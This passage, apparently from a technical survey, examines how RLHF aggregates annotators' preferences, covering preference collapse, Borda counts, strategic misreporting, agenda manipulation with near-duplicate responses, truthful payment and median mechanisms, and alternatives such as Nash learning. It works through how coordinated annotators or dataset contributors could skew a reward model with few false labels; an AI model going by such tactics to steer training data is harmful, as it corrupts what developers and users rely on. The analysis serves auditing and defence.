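Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call the extreme case preference collapse. With no penalty for moving away from the starting model, the trained model always produces the response that 51% of annotators prefer. They also show that the starting model introduces a bias even when the reward model is perfect, because the exact solution multiplies the annotators' odds by the starting model's. This bias can favor either the majority or the minority. If 80% of annotators prefer a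 response that the starting model produces only 1% of the time, then at β = 1 the trained model still produces it only 4% of the time.

They tested this on two open-weight models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, using a version of HH-RLHF. For each prompt they drew two responses. The starting model usually made one far more likely than the other, while the reward model's preferences were much more even. They then replaced the KL penalty with a term that rewards varied output but leaves out responses that are very unlikely under the starting model. This brought the trained model closer to the reward model's preferences, reducing their measure of mismatch, where 0 is perfect, from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

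These numbers are about particular strings of text, so they are weak evidence about opinions. A model could strongly favour one of two strings and still express both views equally often, because each view can be worded in thousands of ways. Each added word also lowers a string's probability, and Xiao and colleagues suspect that differences in length explain much of the imbalance. They cite more direct evidence from Santurkar and colleagues, who found that language models often put more than 99% of their probability on the dominant answer to an opinion question, though that figure alone doesn't show how much of the concentration came from training on a reward model.

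Matching the reward model's preferences also reproduces any distortion in them. In the running example, the method would still produce b more often than a, although a is the favorite of twice as many people. To make the output follow the groups' actual shares, a developer needs to combine the comparisons differently.

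## Judging the incentive to misreport

So far, every annotator has reported their real preferences. In the running example, though, the 60% of people who favour a could make the ordinary training method rank it first just by falsely marking c, the weakest response, above b.

Each false label of this kind moves a vote from b to c without affecting a. Because c is far behind, the extra votes are unlikely to make it win. If 100 annotators each compare all three pairs, a keeps its total of 120 votes, b and c each keep their 40 votes against a, and only the vote between b and c changes.

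| Who marks c above b | Votes for b over c | Votes for c over b | a's total | b's total | c's total | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 10 who mean it | 90 | 10 | 120 | 130 | 50 | b |
| Also 11 of the 60 who favour a | 79 | 21 | 120 | 119 | 61 | a |
| Also the other 49 who favour a | 30 | 70 | 120 | 70 | 110 | a |
| Also the 30 who rank b, c, a | 0 | 100 | 120 | 40 | 140 | c |

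With 10 false reports, a and b tie at 120, so a little over 10% of all annotators must misreport to put a first. Putting a first raises average welfare from 2.8 to 6, so dishonesty isn't always bad for the group.

The last row shows how misreporting can lower average welfare. Once all 60 supporters of a mark c above b, the 30 people who rank b, c, a can no longer make b win. They already put a last, so they can't lower its total either. But c is only 10 votes behind a, and they value c at 2 and a at 0. If 11 of them also mark c above b, c wins, although only 10 people like it best. Average welfare falls to 2, the lowest of the three.

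The outcome depends only on how many annotators mark c above b. Response b wins if fewer than 20 do, a wins if between 21 and 79 do, and c wins if more than 80 do. The 60 supporters of a could therefore guarantee that a wins if 21 to 39 of them lie, whatever the other 40 annotators do. Without coordination, each supporter has to guess how many others are lying, and if too many lie, c can win.

Few labels need to change. The 11 annotators in the second row falsify one comparison in three, so less than 4% of all labels are false. On a team of 40 contractors with the same mix of views, five people could do the same.

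An auditor can calculate this threshold for any prompt with known win rates. If an extra share x of annotators marks z above y, y's Borda count falls by x · μ(z). Eliminating y's lead D over a rival therefore takes a share of D/μ(z). In the running example, that is 0.033 ÷ 0.333, or 10%.

### What voting theory proves

Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that the Borda result gives annotators an incentive to misreport. Almost every voting rule has this weakness, by a theorem that Allan Gibbard published in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975. If a rule picks a single winner from people's rankings without using chance, at least three options can win, and people may hold any ranking, then either the rule always elects one fixed person's favourite or someone will sometimes do better by submitting a false ranking.

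With only two options, majority voting gives nobody a reason to lie, because a false vote can only help the option the voter likes less. The same holds for a prompt with two responses if each response has its own score. But if a reward model scores style, a third option can come in from other prompts. An annotator who wants style a could falsely mark style c above style b on a prompt where a doesn't appear.

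Letting the rule use chance helps only a little. Gibbard later showed that a random rule that never rewards lying must be a lottery over two kinds of rule. One kind depends only on one fixed person's ranking, and the other always chooses between the same two options.

The theorem doesn't establish how often misreporting helps a voter, and this varies a lot between rules. In the running example, majority choice is safe from misreporting because the 40 people who dislike a already vote against it in both of its contests and can't hurt it further. Majority choice isn't safe in the lunch example. Curry beats sushi by 5 votes to 4, so one of the colleagues who ranks pizza first could reverse that result by placing sushi above curry. Curry and pizza would then tie for first place with two wins each.

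*Non-manipulable domains for the Borda count* describes the Borda count as "highly vulnerable to strategic manipulation". The paper looks for sets of rankings within which nobody can gain by misreporting their ranking as another in the set. Such a set, if reasonably varied, can contain only as many rankings as there are options. For ten responses, it can contain only ten of the roughly 3.6 million possible rankings.

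Under majority choice, nobody has a reason to misreport their ranking even on much larger sets of rankings. Suppose responses differ only in length, and each person has an ideal length and likes a response less the further it is from that ideal in either direction. With ten responses, 512 rankings fit this pattern, and nobody gains by lying when everyone's ranking is one of them.

The honest rankings in the running example also fit a line from a through b to c. The false ranking a, c, b doesn't fit because it skips over b. A developer who knew this and could see each annotator's full ranking might notice the lie. But in pooled comparisons, a false vote for c over b looks just like an honest one.

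### Changing the ranking without false labels

Siththaranjan and colleagues cite Michael Dummett's *The Borda count and agenda manipulation* (1998) on misreporting, but the article describes a different kind of manipulation. Someone can help option y by adding a new option that every voter ranks immediately below it, so that y may win even though everyone votes honestly.

Suppose the comparison set contains only a and b from the running example, so a wins 60 to 40. Someone who wants b to win adds a slightly worse copy of it, b′, perhaps with a clumsy last sentence. Everyone prefers b to b′, and their views are otherwise unchanged, so a beats both b and b′ 60 to 40. If every pair is sampled equally, a gets 60 + 60 = 120 votes, b gets 40 + 100 = 140, and b′ gets 40. Now b wins because it gets all 100 votes against b′, while a gets only 60.

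The copy has to be visibly worse, because b would win only half of its comparisons with an exact copy, and a would stay ahead. With the worse copy b′, Borda(a) − Borda(b) = 0.1 − 0.5μ(b′), so b comes first once b′ makes up more than a fifth of the sample.

Supporters of a can reply by adding a worse copy of a, which puts a ahead again by 220 to 180. If b's supporters add two more copies of b, each worse than the last, b then leads by 380 to 340. The Crooked Timber blog post *The Borda voting system is fatally defective* (2004) describes a similar contest between two parties that keep adding candidates. It concludes that a workable election would have to restrict who can stand, and that this restriction would amount to a first round of voting.

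For a reward model, the developer effectively runs this first round by choosing the responses that annotators compare. This choice can decide the winner, as shown in the section on sampled responses. A developer, a contractor who supplies responses or a contributor to an open dataset could therefore favour one kind of answer without changing any labels, and checking annotators for honesty would not reveal it. An auditor would need to look for weak responses that closely resemble a leading response and make up a large share of the sample.

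Dummett thought strategic use of this trick was "not greatly to be feared". That may be reasonable for elections, where a new candidate has to persuade people to nominate them, but generating another response takes almost no effort, and developers can produce weak near-copies by accident. Dummett's correction stops treating every step in a voter's ranking as equally large and uses the rankings themselves to estimate how different voters think two options are. Dummett reports in the abstract that this often undoes the effect, though not always, and questions whether undoing it completely is desirable. The correction needs voters' full rankings, which pooled comparisons don't contain.

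### How much a false label gains

The incentive to misreport also depends on what happens after the developer fits the reward model. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, find a case in which pooled comparisons give nobody a reason to lie. In that case, the trained model chooses between two responses at a time, picking each with the probability that the Bradley–Terry fit assigns to it. Each pair comes up as often in use as in training, and annotators always choose the response they value more.

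Misreporting hurts the labeler here because the fit matches each response's total wins. The value each person gets from the model, averaged over the pairs, depends only on how often each response wins overall, and one label moves one win from one response to another. If someone who values b at 3 and c at 2 marks c above b, the model gives c in place of some b answers and gives a just as often as before, so they end up worse off.

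Actual training usually favours the top response much more strongly. The next table shows the average value that a supporter of a gets from the trained model's responses, first when everyone is honest and then when 10 of the 60 supporters mark c above b. It uses the exact solution for a starting model that produces a, b and c equally often.

| KL penalty β | Everyone honest | 10 of the 60 lie |
|---|---|---|
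| 1 | 5.64 | 5.71 |
| 0.1 | 4.32 | 6.50 |

Lying raises the value by about 1% at β = 1 and by 50% at β = 0.1, where a slight change in the scores shifts a large share of the output from b to a. A developer who optimizes harder against the reward model therefore gives annotators more reason to manipulate it.

### Who could do this in practice

A successful manipulator has to care what the model produces, know roughly how others will vote, and supply or coordinate enough labels to change the ranking. Someone who expects a to beat b easily has no reason to lie, and someone who misjudges the other votes could help c win.

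Paid annotators often lack both the motive and the information to misreport strategically. A contractor comparing two answers to a stranger's question may never use the model, usually doesn't see colleagues' labels, and may not know which other responses are in the sample. Most contractors probably gain more from finishing quickly or agreeing with the people who check their work. These motives can also distort labels, but they don't push the model towards the annotator's own favourite response.

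People who use a product have more at stake, since the model they rate is the one they will get. A single user among millions still has almost no influence. An organized group is a more realistic threat, because its members can agree on a goal and share information. They could also decide how many of them should lie, which would solve the coordination problem in the running example. A political campaign or a company that wants favourable mentions might have reason to organize one.

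Recent literature on strategic feedback is mostly theoretical. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* warns that annotators become strategic once they understand the aggregation rule, but it supports the warning with the Borda theorem and gives no observed cases. Wojtowicz and colleagues also treat misreporting as a theoretical possibility. Neither paper measures how often annotators misreport, so the size of the problem in real training data is unknown. Measuring it would be difficult because annotators who consistently misreport look like annotators with unusual preferences.

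Researchers have better evidence of feedback problems that don't require users to be strategic. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chatbot system in production whose developers found users' thumbs-up ratings unsuitable as a direct training target. Users often gave no rating to a useful clarifying question but rewarded the final answer. They also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The developers now use predicted ratings only as an extra score when choosing among sampled responses.

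Inconsistency can also have a large effect. Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the most inconsistent annotators shifted average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. A developer who sees a shift that large shouldn't assume anyone was trying to manipulate the model.

*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a way to check feedback from unvetted users. The developer sometimes shows users a pair of answers from two models, one known to be better, and gives more weight to users who tend to prefer the better model's answer. This should help with careless users. But a strategic user could pass the check by answering honestly on most questions and lying on the few they care about. The check could also give too little weight to honest users with unusual tastes.

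### Charging annotators for their influence

Charging annotators for the effect their answers have on others can give them a reason to report honestly. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) adapts this idea from auction theory. Each annotator reports a probability for each possible answer instead of picking one. The developer combines the reports into the distribution with the smallest total distance from them. Each annotator then pays the amount by which their report increases the total distance between the result and the other annotators' reports.

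Suppose three annotators compare two answers. One gives the first answer a probability of 0.6 and the other two give it 0.2. If we measure distance by the squared difference, the combined probability is the average, 0.33. The table shows what happens if the first annotator exaggerates.

| First annotator's report | Combined probability | Squared distance from their true view | Charge | Total loss |
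|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (honest) | 0.33 | 0.071 | 0.036 | 0.107 |
| 1.0 (exaggerated) | 0.47 | 0.018 | 0.142 | 0.160 |

Exaggerating moves the result closer to the first annotator's view, but the charge more than cancels the gain. Park and colleagues prove that under this scheme honesty is at least as good as lying, whatever the others report. They also prove that the result maximizes total welfare, defined as closeness to people's true opinions.

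The scheme charges honest dissenters the most. In the example, the first annotator pays four times as much as each of the other two for disagreeing with them. The scheme also assumes that annotators care about the result and would trade it off against money at a known rate. An annotator who doesn't care about the result would want only to avoid the charge, and could do so by reporting what the others are likely to say. The scheme could therefore make most paid contractors' labels less honest.

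Park and colleagues suggest that a government could impose the charges as taxes, or that a company could build them into annotators' pay. Their experiments test other parts of the paper, so the scheme remains untested with real annotators.

### Using the median annotator

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, look for a method that needs no payments. They assume the developer knows who gave each label and that each annotator's reward is a weighted sum of known features. A dishonest annotator labels as if their weights were different.

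They first show that methods designed for diverse preferences can be easy to manipulate. One example is MaxMin-RLHF, the method from the previous section that helps whoever is worst off. Suppose one annotator values only detail and another values detail and warmth equally. The first response is worth 0.5 to both. The second has more detail and no warmth, so it is worth 0.75 to the first annotator and 0.375 to the second. MaxMin-RLHF picks the first response. If the first annotator pretends to dislike warmth, the first response appears to be worth 0 to that annotator, and MaxMin-RLHF switches to the second.

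If a method instead adds up everyone's estimated rewards, a single annotator can make the result almost worthless to everyone by pretending to care enormously about a feature that nobody values. The Borda count limits this damage. One annotator in 40 who labels as much as the others can change any win rate by at most 2.5 percentage points, however strongly they claim to feel.

Kleine Buening and colleagues then use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to prove that, in the worst case, any method that never rewards lying achieves at most 1/k of the best possible average welfare, where k is the number of annotators. The proof uses the fact that such a method may have to follow one person. Suppose that person values one response at 1 and another at 0.99, while 39 others value the first at almost nothing and the second at 1. Choosing the first response gives a total value of about 1, while choosing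 the second gives about 40. Picking the person to follow at random doesn't remove the limit. If 40 people have 40 different favourites but share a second choice that they like almost as much, the method will almost never pick the shared choice.

To avoid this limit, they restrict the problem. Their method fits a separate reward to each annotator and takes the median weight on each feature. If you like long responses and the median annotator doesn't, claiming to like them even more doesn't change the median. To allow for estimation error, the method then chooses the policy that does best under the least favourable plausible weights. The most anyone can gain by lying shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of labels per annotator.

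This works only if the trained model can adjust every feature independently. That seems unlikely for text, since a response can't be both as short and as detailed as possible. It also takes a lot of data, because part of the bound on lost welfare grows with k/√n, where k is the number of annotators and n is the number of labels from each. If the number of annotators doubles, each annotator must give four times as many labels to keep that part the same, which makes eight times as many labels in total.

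The proof that the method approaches the best average welfare has another gap because it assumes that the median weight approaches the average weight as more annotators join. This can fail when preferences are lopsided. If 60% of people put a weight of 1 on a feature and 40% put a weight of −4 on it, the average is −1 but the median stays at 1, however many people take part. Like majority choice, the median may not reflect a minority's stronger preferences.

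### Following a random annotator

Wojtowicz and colleagues study a simpler rule, random dictatorship, in which the model answers each question the way a randomly chosen person would want. Nobody gains by lying, because a person's report matters only when the rule picks them, and then they want it to be accurate. In the running example, the rule produces response a 60% of the time, b 30% and c 10%. Its average welfare is 4.64, compared with 2.8 for the Borda winner and 6 for a.

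Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, when everyone's values are weighted sums of the same features, a developer can use a single model, rather than one for each person, to match this lottery's average effect on each person, or come arbitrarily close to it. The developer still has to learn what each person wants and fix everyone's chance of selection before collecting reports.

In the worst case, the rule loses almost all of the achievable welfare. This happens in more extreme versions of the grant example, where a small group cares far more than the majority, because the randomly chosen person almost always comes from the majority.

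Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the rule on people's choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. The rule lost only a limited share of the best achievable welfare on all four datasets, because disagreements there rarely took this extreme form. But the researchers estimated how strongly people felt from how predictable their choices were, which can't separate strong feelings from careful answers. The true loss could be larger if the people with the most at stake were also the least consistent.

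## Measuring hidden disagreement and choosing another way to aggregate

The datasets on which random dictatorship did well may not resemble a developer's own data, so it is worth measuring how often the choice of rule changes the winner before replacing the ordinary fit.

### Auditing a sample of prompts

The audit starts with the comparison log kept during data collection. For each comparison, the log should record who gave the label (an anonymous number is enough), the labelling instructions, and the size of any panel that voted. It should also record how the pipeline chose the two responses, including which model wrote each one and any filtering. Saving this information takes almost no effort, and it is usually impossible to reconstruct later.

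The next step is to collect repeated labels on a small set of prompts. Some prompts should be random, so that the results generalise, and others should be ones where a mistake would be serious. Three responses to each of 100 prompts make 300 pairs. At 100 labels per pair, that is 30,000 labels, somewhat fewer than the roughly 38,000 in MultiPref. The set should include pairs of weak responses, because b's lead in the running example comes entirely from its comparison with c.

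Some annotators should judge the same pair twice, a few days apart, to help separate noise from steady disagreement, which a single round of labels can't do. With the 73 to 27 split from the first section, if everyone leans towards y to the same degree and chooses with noise, each person switches answers 39% of the time (2 × 0.73 × 0.27). If 73 people always prefer y and 27 always prefer z, nobody switches. Swapping the order of the two responses the second time makes it harder to answer from memory and shows whether order affects the answers.

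The auditor can then estimate the win rates. With 100 labels per pair, the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so a close contest like the one between a and b will often stay undecided. If the same people labelled many pairs, the auditor should estimate the uncertainty by resampling people rather than labels, because one person's answers tend to be correlated.

Small panels make agreement look stronger than it is. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) reports that in HelpSteer2, which has about 3.5 annotators per pair, an average of 74% chose the more popular response. But if annotators flipped coins, that average would be 75% with three labels per pair and 69% with four. A better measure is how often two randomly chosen annotators disagree, which is 50% for coin flips whatever the size of the panel.

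The auditor uses the win rates to rank the responses by Borda count, by the Copeland rule, and by a Bradley–Terry fit with a separate score for each response. The trained reward model's scores give a fourth ranking. Each kind of mismatch between these rankings suggests a different cause.

| Orders that differ | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| Trained reward model and separate-score fit | Shared parameters, or too few labels in the training data |
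| Separate-score fit and Borda count | Uneven pairing, or a penalty on large scores |
| Borda count and Copeland rule | Large margins over some responses outweigh a majority vote |
| Borda counts under two sampling distributions | The choice of responses to compare |

The auditor should also recompute the Borda counts under other plausible sampling distributions, such as equal shares, the language model's current output, or the weights for near-duplicates described earlier. It is also easy to calculate how far μ must move to change an order. For two responses y and z, let k(x) = P(y≻x) − P(z≻x) for every response x, including y and z. The lead of y over z is the average of k(x) over x drawn from μ. Moving sampling probability from the response with the largest k to the one with the smallest reduces the lead fastest, so the two tie after a shift of

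lead ÷ (largest k − smallest k),

provided the first response has that much probability to give up. In the running example, k is −0.1 for a and b and 0.3 for c, so b's lead of 0.033 disappears after a shift of 0.083. This is the cut in c's share from a third to a quarter that produced a tie earlier.

Finally, the developer can list the prompts where any of these orders have different winners and read the responses. The running example would appear on this list twice, because a wins under the Copeland rule and also under the Borda count when c is rare. If few prompts appear and the differences look trivial, the developer can probably keep the ordinary fit.

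### Fitting a spread of scores

Repeated labels are too expensive to collect for every prompt. Distributional preference learning (DPL), which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed alongside their Borda result, is a way to look for disagreement in ordinary pooled comparisons. The reward model gives each response a probability distribution over scores, meant to cover the scores that different people or labelling criteria would give it.

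In the mean-and-variance variant, the distribution is a bell curve with mean r(y) and standard deviation s(y). The loss for a comparison is

−log Φ((r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)) / √(s(y⁺)² + s(y⁻)²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If every response had the same s, this would be the Thurstone–Mosteller model. Separate values of s let a response win 60% of its comparisons against strong and weak opponents alike, because a wide spread matters more than small differences between opponents.

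The categorical variant uses ten evenly spaced scores from 0 to 1 and learns a probability p_i(y) for each. Its loss is

−log (sum over i and j of p_i(y⁺) · p_j(y⁻) · c_ij),

where c_ij is 1 if score i is higher than score j, one half if they are equal and 0 otherwise. Siththaranjan and colleagues also add a small bonus for spread-out distributions, which stabilises training.

Both variants give a measure of hidden context for the whole dataset:

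r² = variance of the mean scores ÷ (variance of the mean scores + average variance within a response).

The r² is the share of the variation in scores that the responses account for, so a low r² means that much of the variation comes from something that isn't in the model's input.

The categorical variant can exactly reproduce all three win rates in the running example, which no set of single scores could do. One solution scores a at 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, b at 5/9 with probability 0.9 and 3/9 otherwise, and c at 4/9 every time. The mean scores are 0.60 for a, 0.53 for b and 0.44 for c, so a comes first, as it does by average welfare.

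The fit doesn't get around the impossibility result, because other distributions would match the same data. The r² of this solution is about 0.05, while the same formula applied to people's actual values gives 0.27. DPL also treats the scores of two responses as independent, although the same person judges both. DPL is better at flagging responses for an auditor to read than at measuring how strongly people care.

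### A test on helpfulness and harmlessness

In 2023, Siththaranjan and colleagues tested DPL by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on HH-RLHF. Their first attempt failed to create hidden context because most prompts in the harmlessness data were attempts to provoke bad behaviour, so the reward model could infer from the prompt which criterion the annotators had used. They therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data under the opposite criterion. When GPT-3.5 used the same criterion as the human annotators, it agreed with them 63% of the time, about as often as Anthropic's researchers agreed with their own annotators.

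| Labels used in training | r², mean and variance | r², categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Mixing the criteria lowered r² in both variants, as expected if r² detects hidden context. The r² values can't be compared between variants, because 0.53 came from mixed labels in one and from harmlessness labels alone in the other. An auditor therefore needs a baseline, such as the r² of the same variant trained on labels from a single set of instructions.

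They also tested whether the spread could help avoid harmful replies, using the 187 pairs of safe and harmful replies from the jailbreak test described earlier. The DPL models scored each reply by either its mean or its 1% quantile, the score it falls below only 1% of the time.

| Model trained on both kinds of label | Harmful reply scored higher | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 25.1% | 68.2% |
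| Mean and variance, scored by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and variance, scored by 1% quantile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, scored by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, scored by 1% quantile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious categorical model made this mistake on 25 pairs, compared with 47 for the ordinary model, but its accuracy on helpfulness was two points lower. The improvement comes entirely from the cautious scoring, because both DPL models did worse than the ordinary one when scored by their means. A helpful but harmful reply gets a high mean and a wide spread, so its 1% quantile is low. The experiment compared scores on fixed pairs and did not train a chatbot against those scores, so it is unclear how well the protection would hold up under further optimization.

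Caution is sensible when the disagreement is about safety, but it can be a bad rule elsewhere. In the running example, the distributions above have 1% quantiles of 0 for a, 3/9 for b and 4/9 for c. The cautious model would rank c first, although 90% of people prefer b to c and c has the lowest average welfare of the three.

### Telling divided opinion from agreement

In research presented in 2025, Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary reward models predict similar rewards for pairs that divide annotators and pairs on which they largely agree, whether the models are fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss or by regression on ratings. One likely reason is that a single label or a majority vote makes a divided pair look like a clear win in the training data.

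They recommend judging reward models on two tasks. The first is predicting which response an annotator prefers, measured by the usual accuracy against every annotator's label. The second is identifying pairs on which annotators disagree, measured by AUROC, the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen pair of this kind a higher disagreement score than a randomly chosen pair on which annotators agree. Random guessing would score 0.5.

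Their own models also learn a mean and a variance, but they train on all the annotators' labels for each pair to match the distribution of those labels. This gives the model direct evidence of disagreement, whereas DPL on single labels has to infer it from how similar responses fare. Training requires several labels per pair, but the model can then flag likely disagreements on new pairs for much less than the cost of more annotators. An auditor could use the repeated labels from the audit to measure AUROC for either kind of model.

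### Changing the rule with pooled comparisons

Some remedies need no new kind of data. If the problem is near-duplicates or an arbitrary sampling distribution, the weighted loss described earlier is enough. If the ordinary fit ranks responses against majority preference, the developer can train on majority votes or use a rule that mostly ignores margins.

Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity*, study one such rule, which picks the order that agrees with the most labels. In the running example, with 100 labels per pair, the order a, b, c agrees with 210 of the 300 labels and b, a, c with 190. If the majority preferences on each pair form a single order, the rule finds it even when the developer sampled some pairs much more often than others, as long as every pair has enough labels.

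Zhang and Chen prove that the method recovers the true order when every rater leans towards that order, though to different degrees. People with consistently opposite tastes violate this assumption. But if each label comes from a different, randomly chosen person, the pooled labels behave as if they came from one noisy rater, so the argument should still work when the majority preferences between pairs fit a single order. Finding the best order is NP-hard, so the known exact methods become impractical as the list grows. The method also produces only an order, while training a language model requires scores.

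**Nash learning.** When majorities form a cycle, any single order contradicts at least one of them. The maximal lotteries rule instead outputs an unbeaten mixture of responses. In the earlier cycle of d, e and f, it produces d and f 42% of the time each and e 15% of the time. If a developer adds an exact copy of f, the two copies share f's 42% and the other probabilities stay the same, whereas adding the copy moved e into first place under both the Borda count and the Copeland rule. Halpern and colleagues warn in their 2026 survey that this protection covers only exact copies, because even very close copies can change the lottery.

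Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced, applies the same idea to language models. The developer trains a preference model that takes two responses and predicts how often people prefer the first, so it doesn't have to fit everything into one score per response. The language model then trains against its own output, trying to produce responses that win. In practice the objective also includes a KL penalty of strength τ. At equilibrium,

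π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · e^(w(y)/τ),

where w(y) is y's average win rate against responses from π itself.

So w is a Borda count whose opponents come from the trained model instead of from μ. This is why the method helps in the running example. As the model produces c less often, b gets less credit for beating it. If the starting model produces all three responses equally often, the equilibrium with τ = 0.1 produces a 63% of the time, b 30% and c 7%. With τ = 0.02 it produces a about 99% of the time. (τ is not comparable with the earlier β, because win rates lie between 0 and 1 and scores do not.)

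Nash learning also gives the best worst-case guarantee on average welfare that pooled comparisons allow, and Gölz and colleagues prove that the guarantee still holds when the model can move only a limited distance from its starting point. But self-play is more complicated than fitting scores, and the preference model still has to predict the results of comparisons that annotators may rarely have judged. Nash learning also doesn't help a minority when there are only two responses to choose from. Without a KL penalty, it collapses onto the majority's response, as ordinary training does.

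**Proportional output.** To give each response roughly the share of output that matches the people who like it best, a developer would ideally know everyone's first choice. Pooled comparisons don't contain this, but they do limit it. Everyone who ranks y first prefers it to every alternative, so the share of such people can't exceed y's lowest win rate, u(y). Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose producing each response in proportion to this limit:

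π(y) = u(y) ÷ (sum of u over all responses).

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of people who rank it first | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Lowest win rate, u | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Share of output | 55% | 36% | 9% |

The result is close to the true shares, and exact when there are only two responses, so the college chatbot would mention the grant in 20% of its answers. Each response gets at least its share of first choices divided by the sum of the limits. That sum is 1.1 here, and a developer can calculate it without knowing the true shares.

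The lie that put a first under the ordinary fit would backfire here. If 11 of a's supporters mark c above b, c's limit rises to 0.21 and a's share of the output falls from 55% to 50%. Kim and colleagues also prove that, in general, a group that makes up a share g of the population can't raise its favourite above (1 + g)/2 of the output by misreporting. This bound is weak for small groups and much looser than the guarantees of the truthful mechanisms in the previous section.

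In the second population that produced the same reward scores as the running example, nobody ranks c first, yet the method would give c 17% of the output. Near-duplicates also distort the shares. If the running example contains two copies of b, each has a limit of 0.4, and together they get 53% of the output while a falls to 40%, so a developer would need to group similar responses first. With M responses, no method that uses only pooled win rates can guarantee every response more than 2/M of its proper share.

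Kim and colleagues tested the method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The ordinary rule's choices beat a randomly chosen film 78% of the time and Nash learning's choices did so 77% of the time, but both methods gave some films that people had ranked first no chance of being chosen. The proportional method won 60% of the time and gave every film at least 49% of its proper share. An extra setting that favours responses with high limits raised the win rate but made the results less proportional.

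Results on language models were less clear. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, was fine-tuned using simulated preferences to answer ten questions about favourite colours. The worst-served colour got 9% of its proper share, compared with none under DPO, but the win rate against the original model fell from 86% to 62%. On a larger set of instructions, the method scored slightly higher than DPO on proportionality for level of expertise (0.14 against 0.13) and clearly higher for style (0.50 against 0.38). GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, sorted the answers into groups for this measurement, which adds noise. Training takes about as much computation as ordinary RLHF and more than DPO.

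### Matching the split with several reward models

Developers who have several labels per pair can train a small set of reward models instead of one, even if they don't know who gave which label. Halpern and colleagues (2025) call such an ensemble pairwise calibrated if, for every pair, the weighted share of models that score a response higher equals the share of people who prefer it. The developers then train a separate language model with each reward model. They can draw one at random for each request, show users several answers or let them choose.

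In the running example, an ensemble of three reward models with the groups' rankings and weights of 60%, 30% and 10% would be perfectly calibrated. So would an ensemble with weights of 50% on the ranking a, b, c, 10% on a, c, b and 40% on b, c, a. But none of the models in this second ensemble ranks c first, although 10% of people do. The method therefore preserves the split on each pair but may not recover the groups behind it, and sampling from the models may not match people's first choices.

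A few models can approximate the win rates well. If we drew k people at random and used their rankings, the expected squared error on a pair with win rate p would be p(1 − p)/k, never more than 1/(4k). Finding a perfect ensemble is NP-hard even for one prompt with known win rates, so Halpern and colleagues add one model at a time. The first fits the observed vote shares. Each later model fits the remaining errors, and the method then readjusts all the weights. Each added model requires another round of fine-tuning, and the developer has to store and run a language model for each.

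The experiments used up to eight reward models based on Llama-3-8B, on four datasets that included MultiPref and HelpSteer2. Two to four models were often enough to beat the best possible single model on held-out prompts, and improvement tapered off at about six. However, the comparison reduces the single model's prediction on each pair to a yes or a no. When votes split 60 to 40, that prediction is off by 40 points, whereas an ordinary reward model could fit a probability of exactly 60%. The experiments are good evidence that several models can represent a split that one ranking can't, but not that they predict votes better than an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit.

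Even a perfect ensemble will have some measured error, because sampling noise from n labels on a pair adds p(1 − p)/n to the squared error on average. For an even split and four labels, that is about 0.06. The noise adds the same amount for every ensemble, so the developer can still compare ensembles, but the measured error overstates each one's true error on average.

### Linking labels to people

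Getting closer to average welfare requires some information about annotators. The minimum is knowing when two comparisons came from the same person, which an anonymous annotator ID shows.

Shirali and colleagues use such pairs to correct DPO. When people differ in how much more they value y than z, the pooled win rate is approximately

P(y≻z) ≈ σ(Δ) + ½ · σ″(Δ) · V,

where Δ is the average gap in value, V is its variance across people and σ″ is the second derivative of σ. Ordinary DPO leaves out the second term, which pulls the win rate towards one half when people disagree. In the earlier example of summaries, the long one is worth 0.33 more than the medium one on average, with a variance of 3.6. The first term alone predicts that the long summary wins 58% of the time, and both terms together predict 51%. The true figure is 49.7%.

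A second model, trained on linked comparisons, is used to estimate V. It predicts the probability that one person makes two particular choices. Let J₁ be its prediction that someone asked about the same pair twice picks y both times, and J₂ its prediction that they pick y and then z. The two sum to y's win rate, so J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)² is the variance of people's probabilities of picking y. Dividing this variance by the square of σ's slope at Δ gives an estimate of V. Nobody has to judge the same pair twice, because the model generalises from other linked comparisons.

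The approximation is rough when people differ a lot. In the summary example, this estimate of V is 1.8, half the true variance. Such underestimates may help explain why corrections stronger than the theoretical value came closer to the best policy in Shirali and colleagues' simulation, which had 40 possible responses and three types of people. Ordinary DPO favoured a compromise between the types, while the corrected version favoured the responses with the highest average value. They did not test the correction on a language model. The correction also can't show which response has the higher average value when people split evenly, because swapping y and z in everyone's preferences changes neither the win rate nor the variance.

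Linked labels can reveal more under stronger assumptions. The 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues describes results for people whose values are weighted sums of known features. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify how preferences vary across the population, so a developer could optimise any measure of welfare, including Nash welfare. It can also help to ask people to pick the best of three responses, or to record how long they take to decide, which gives some indication of how strongly they feel.

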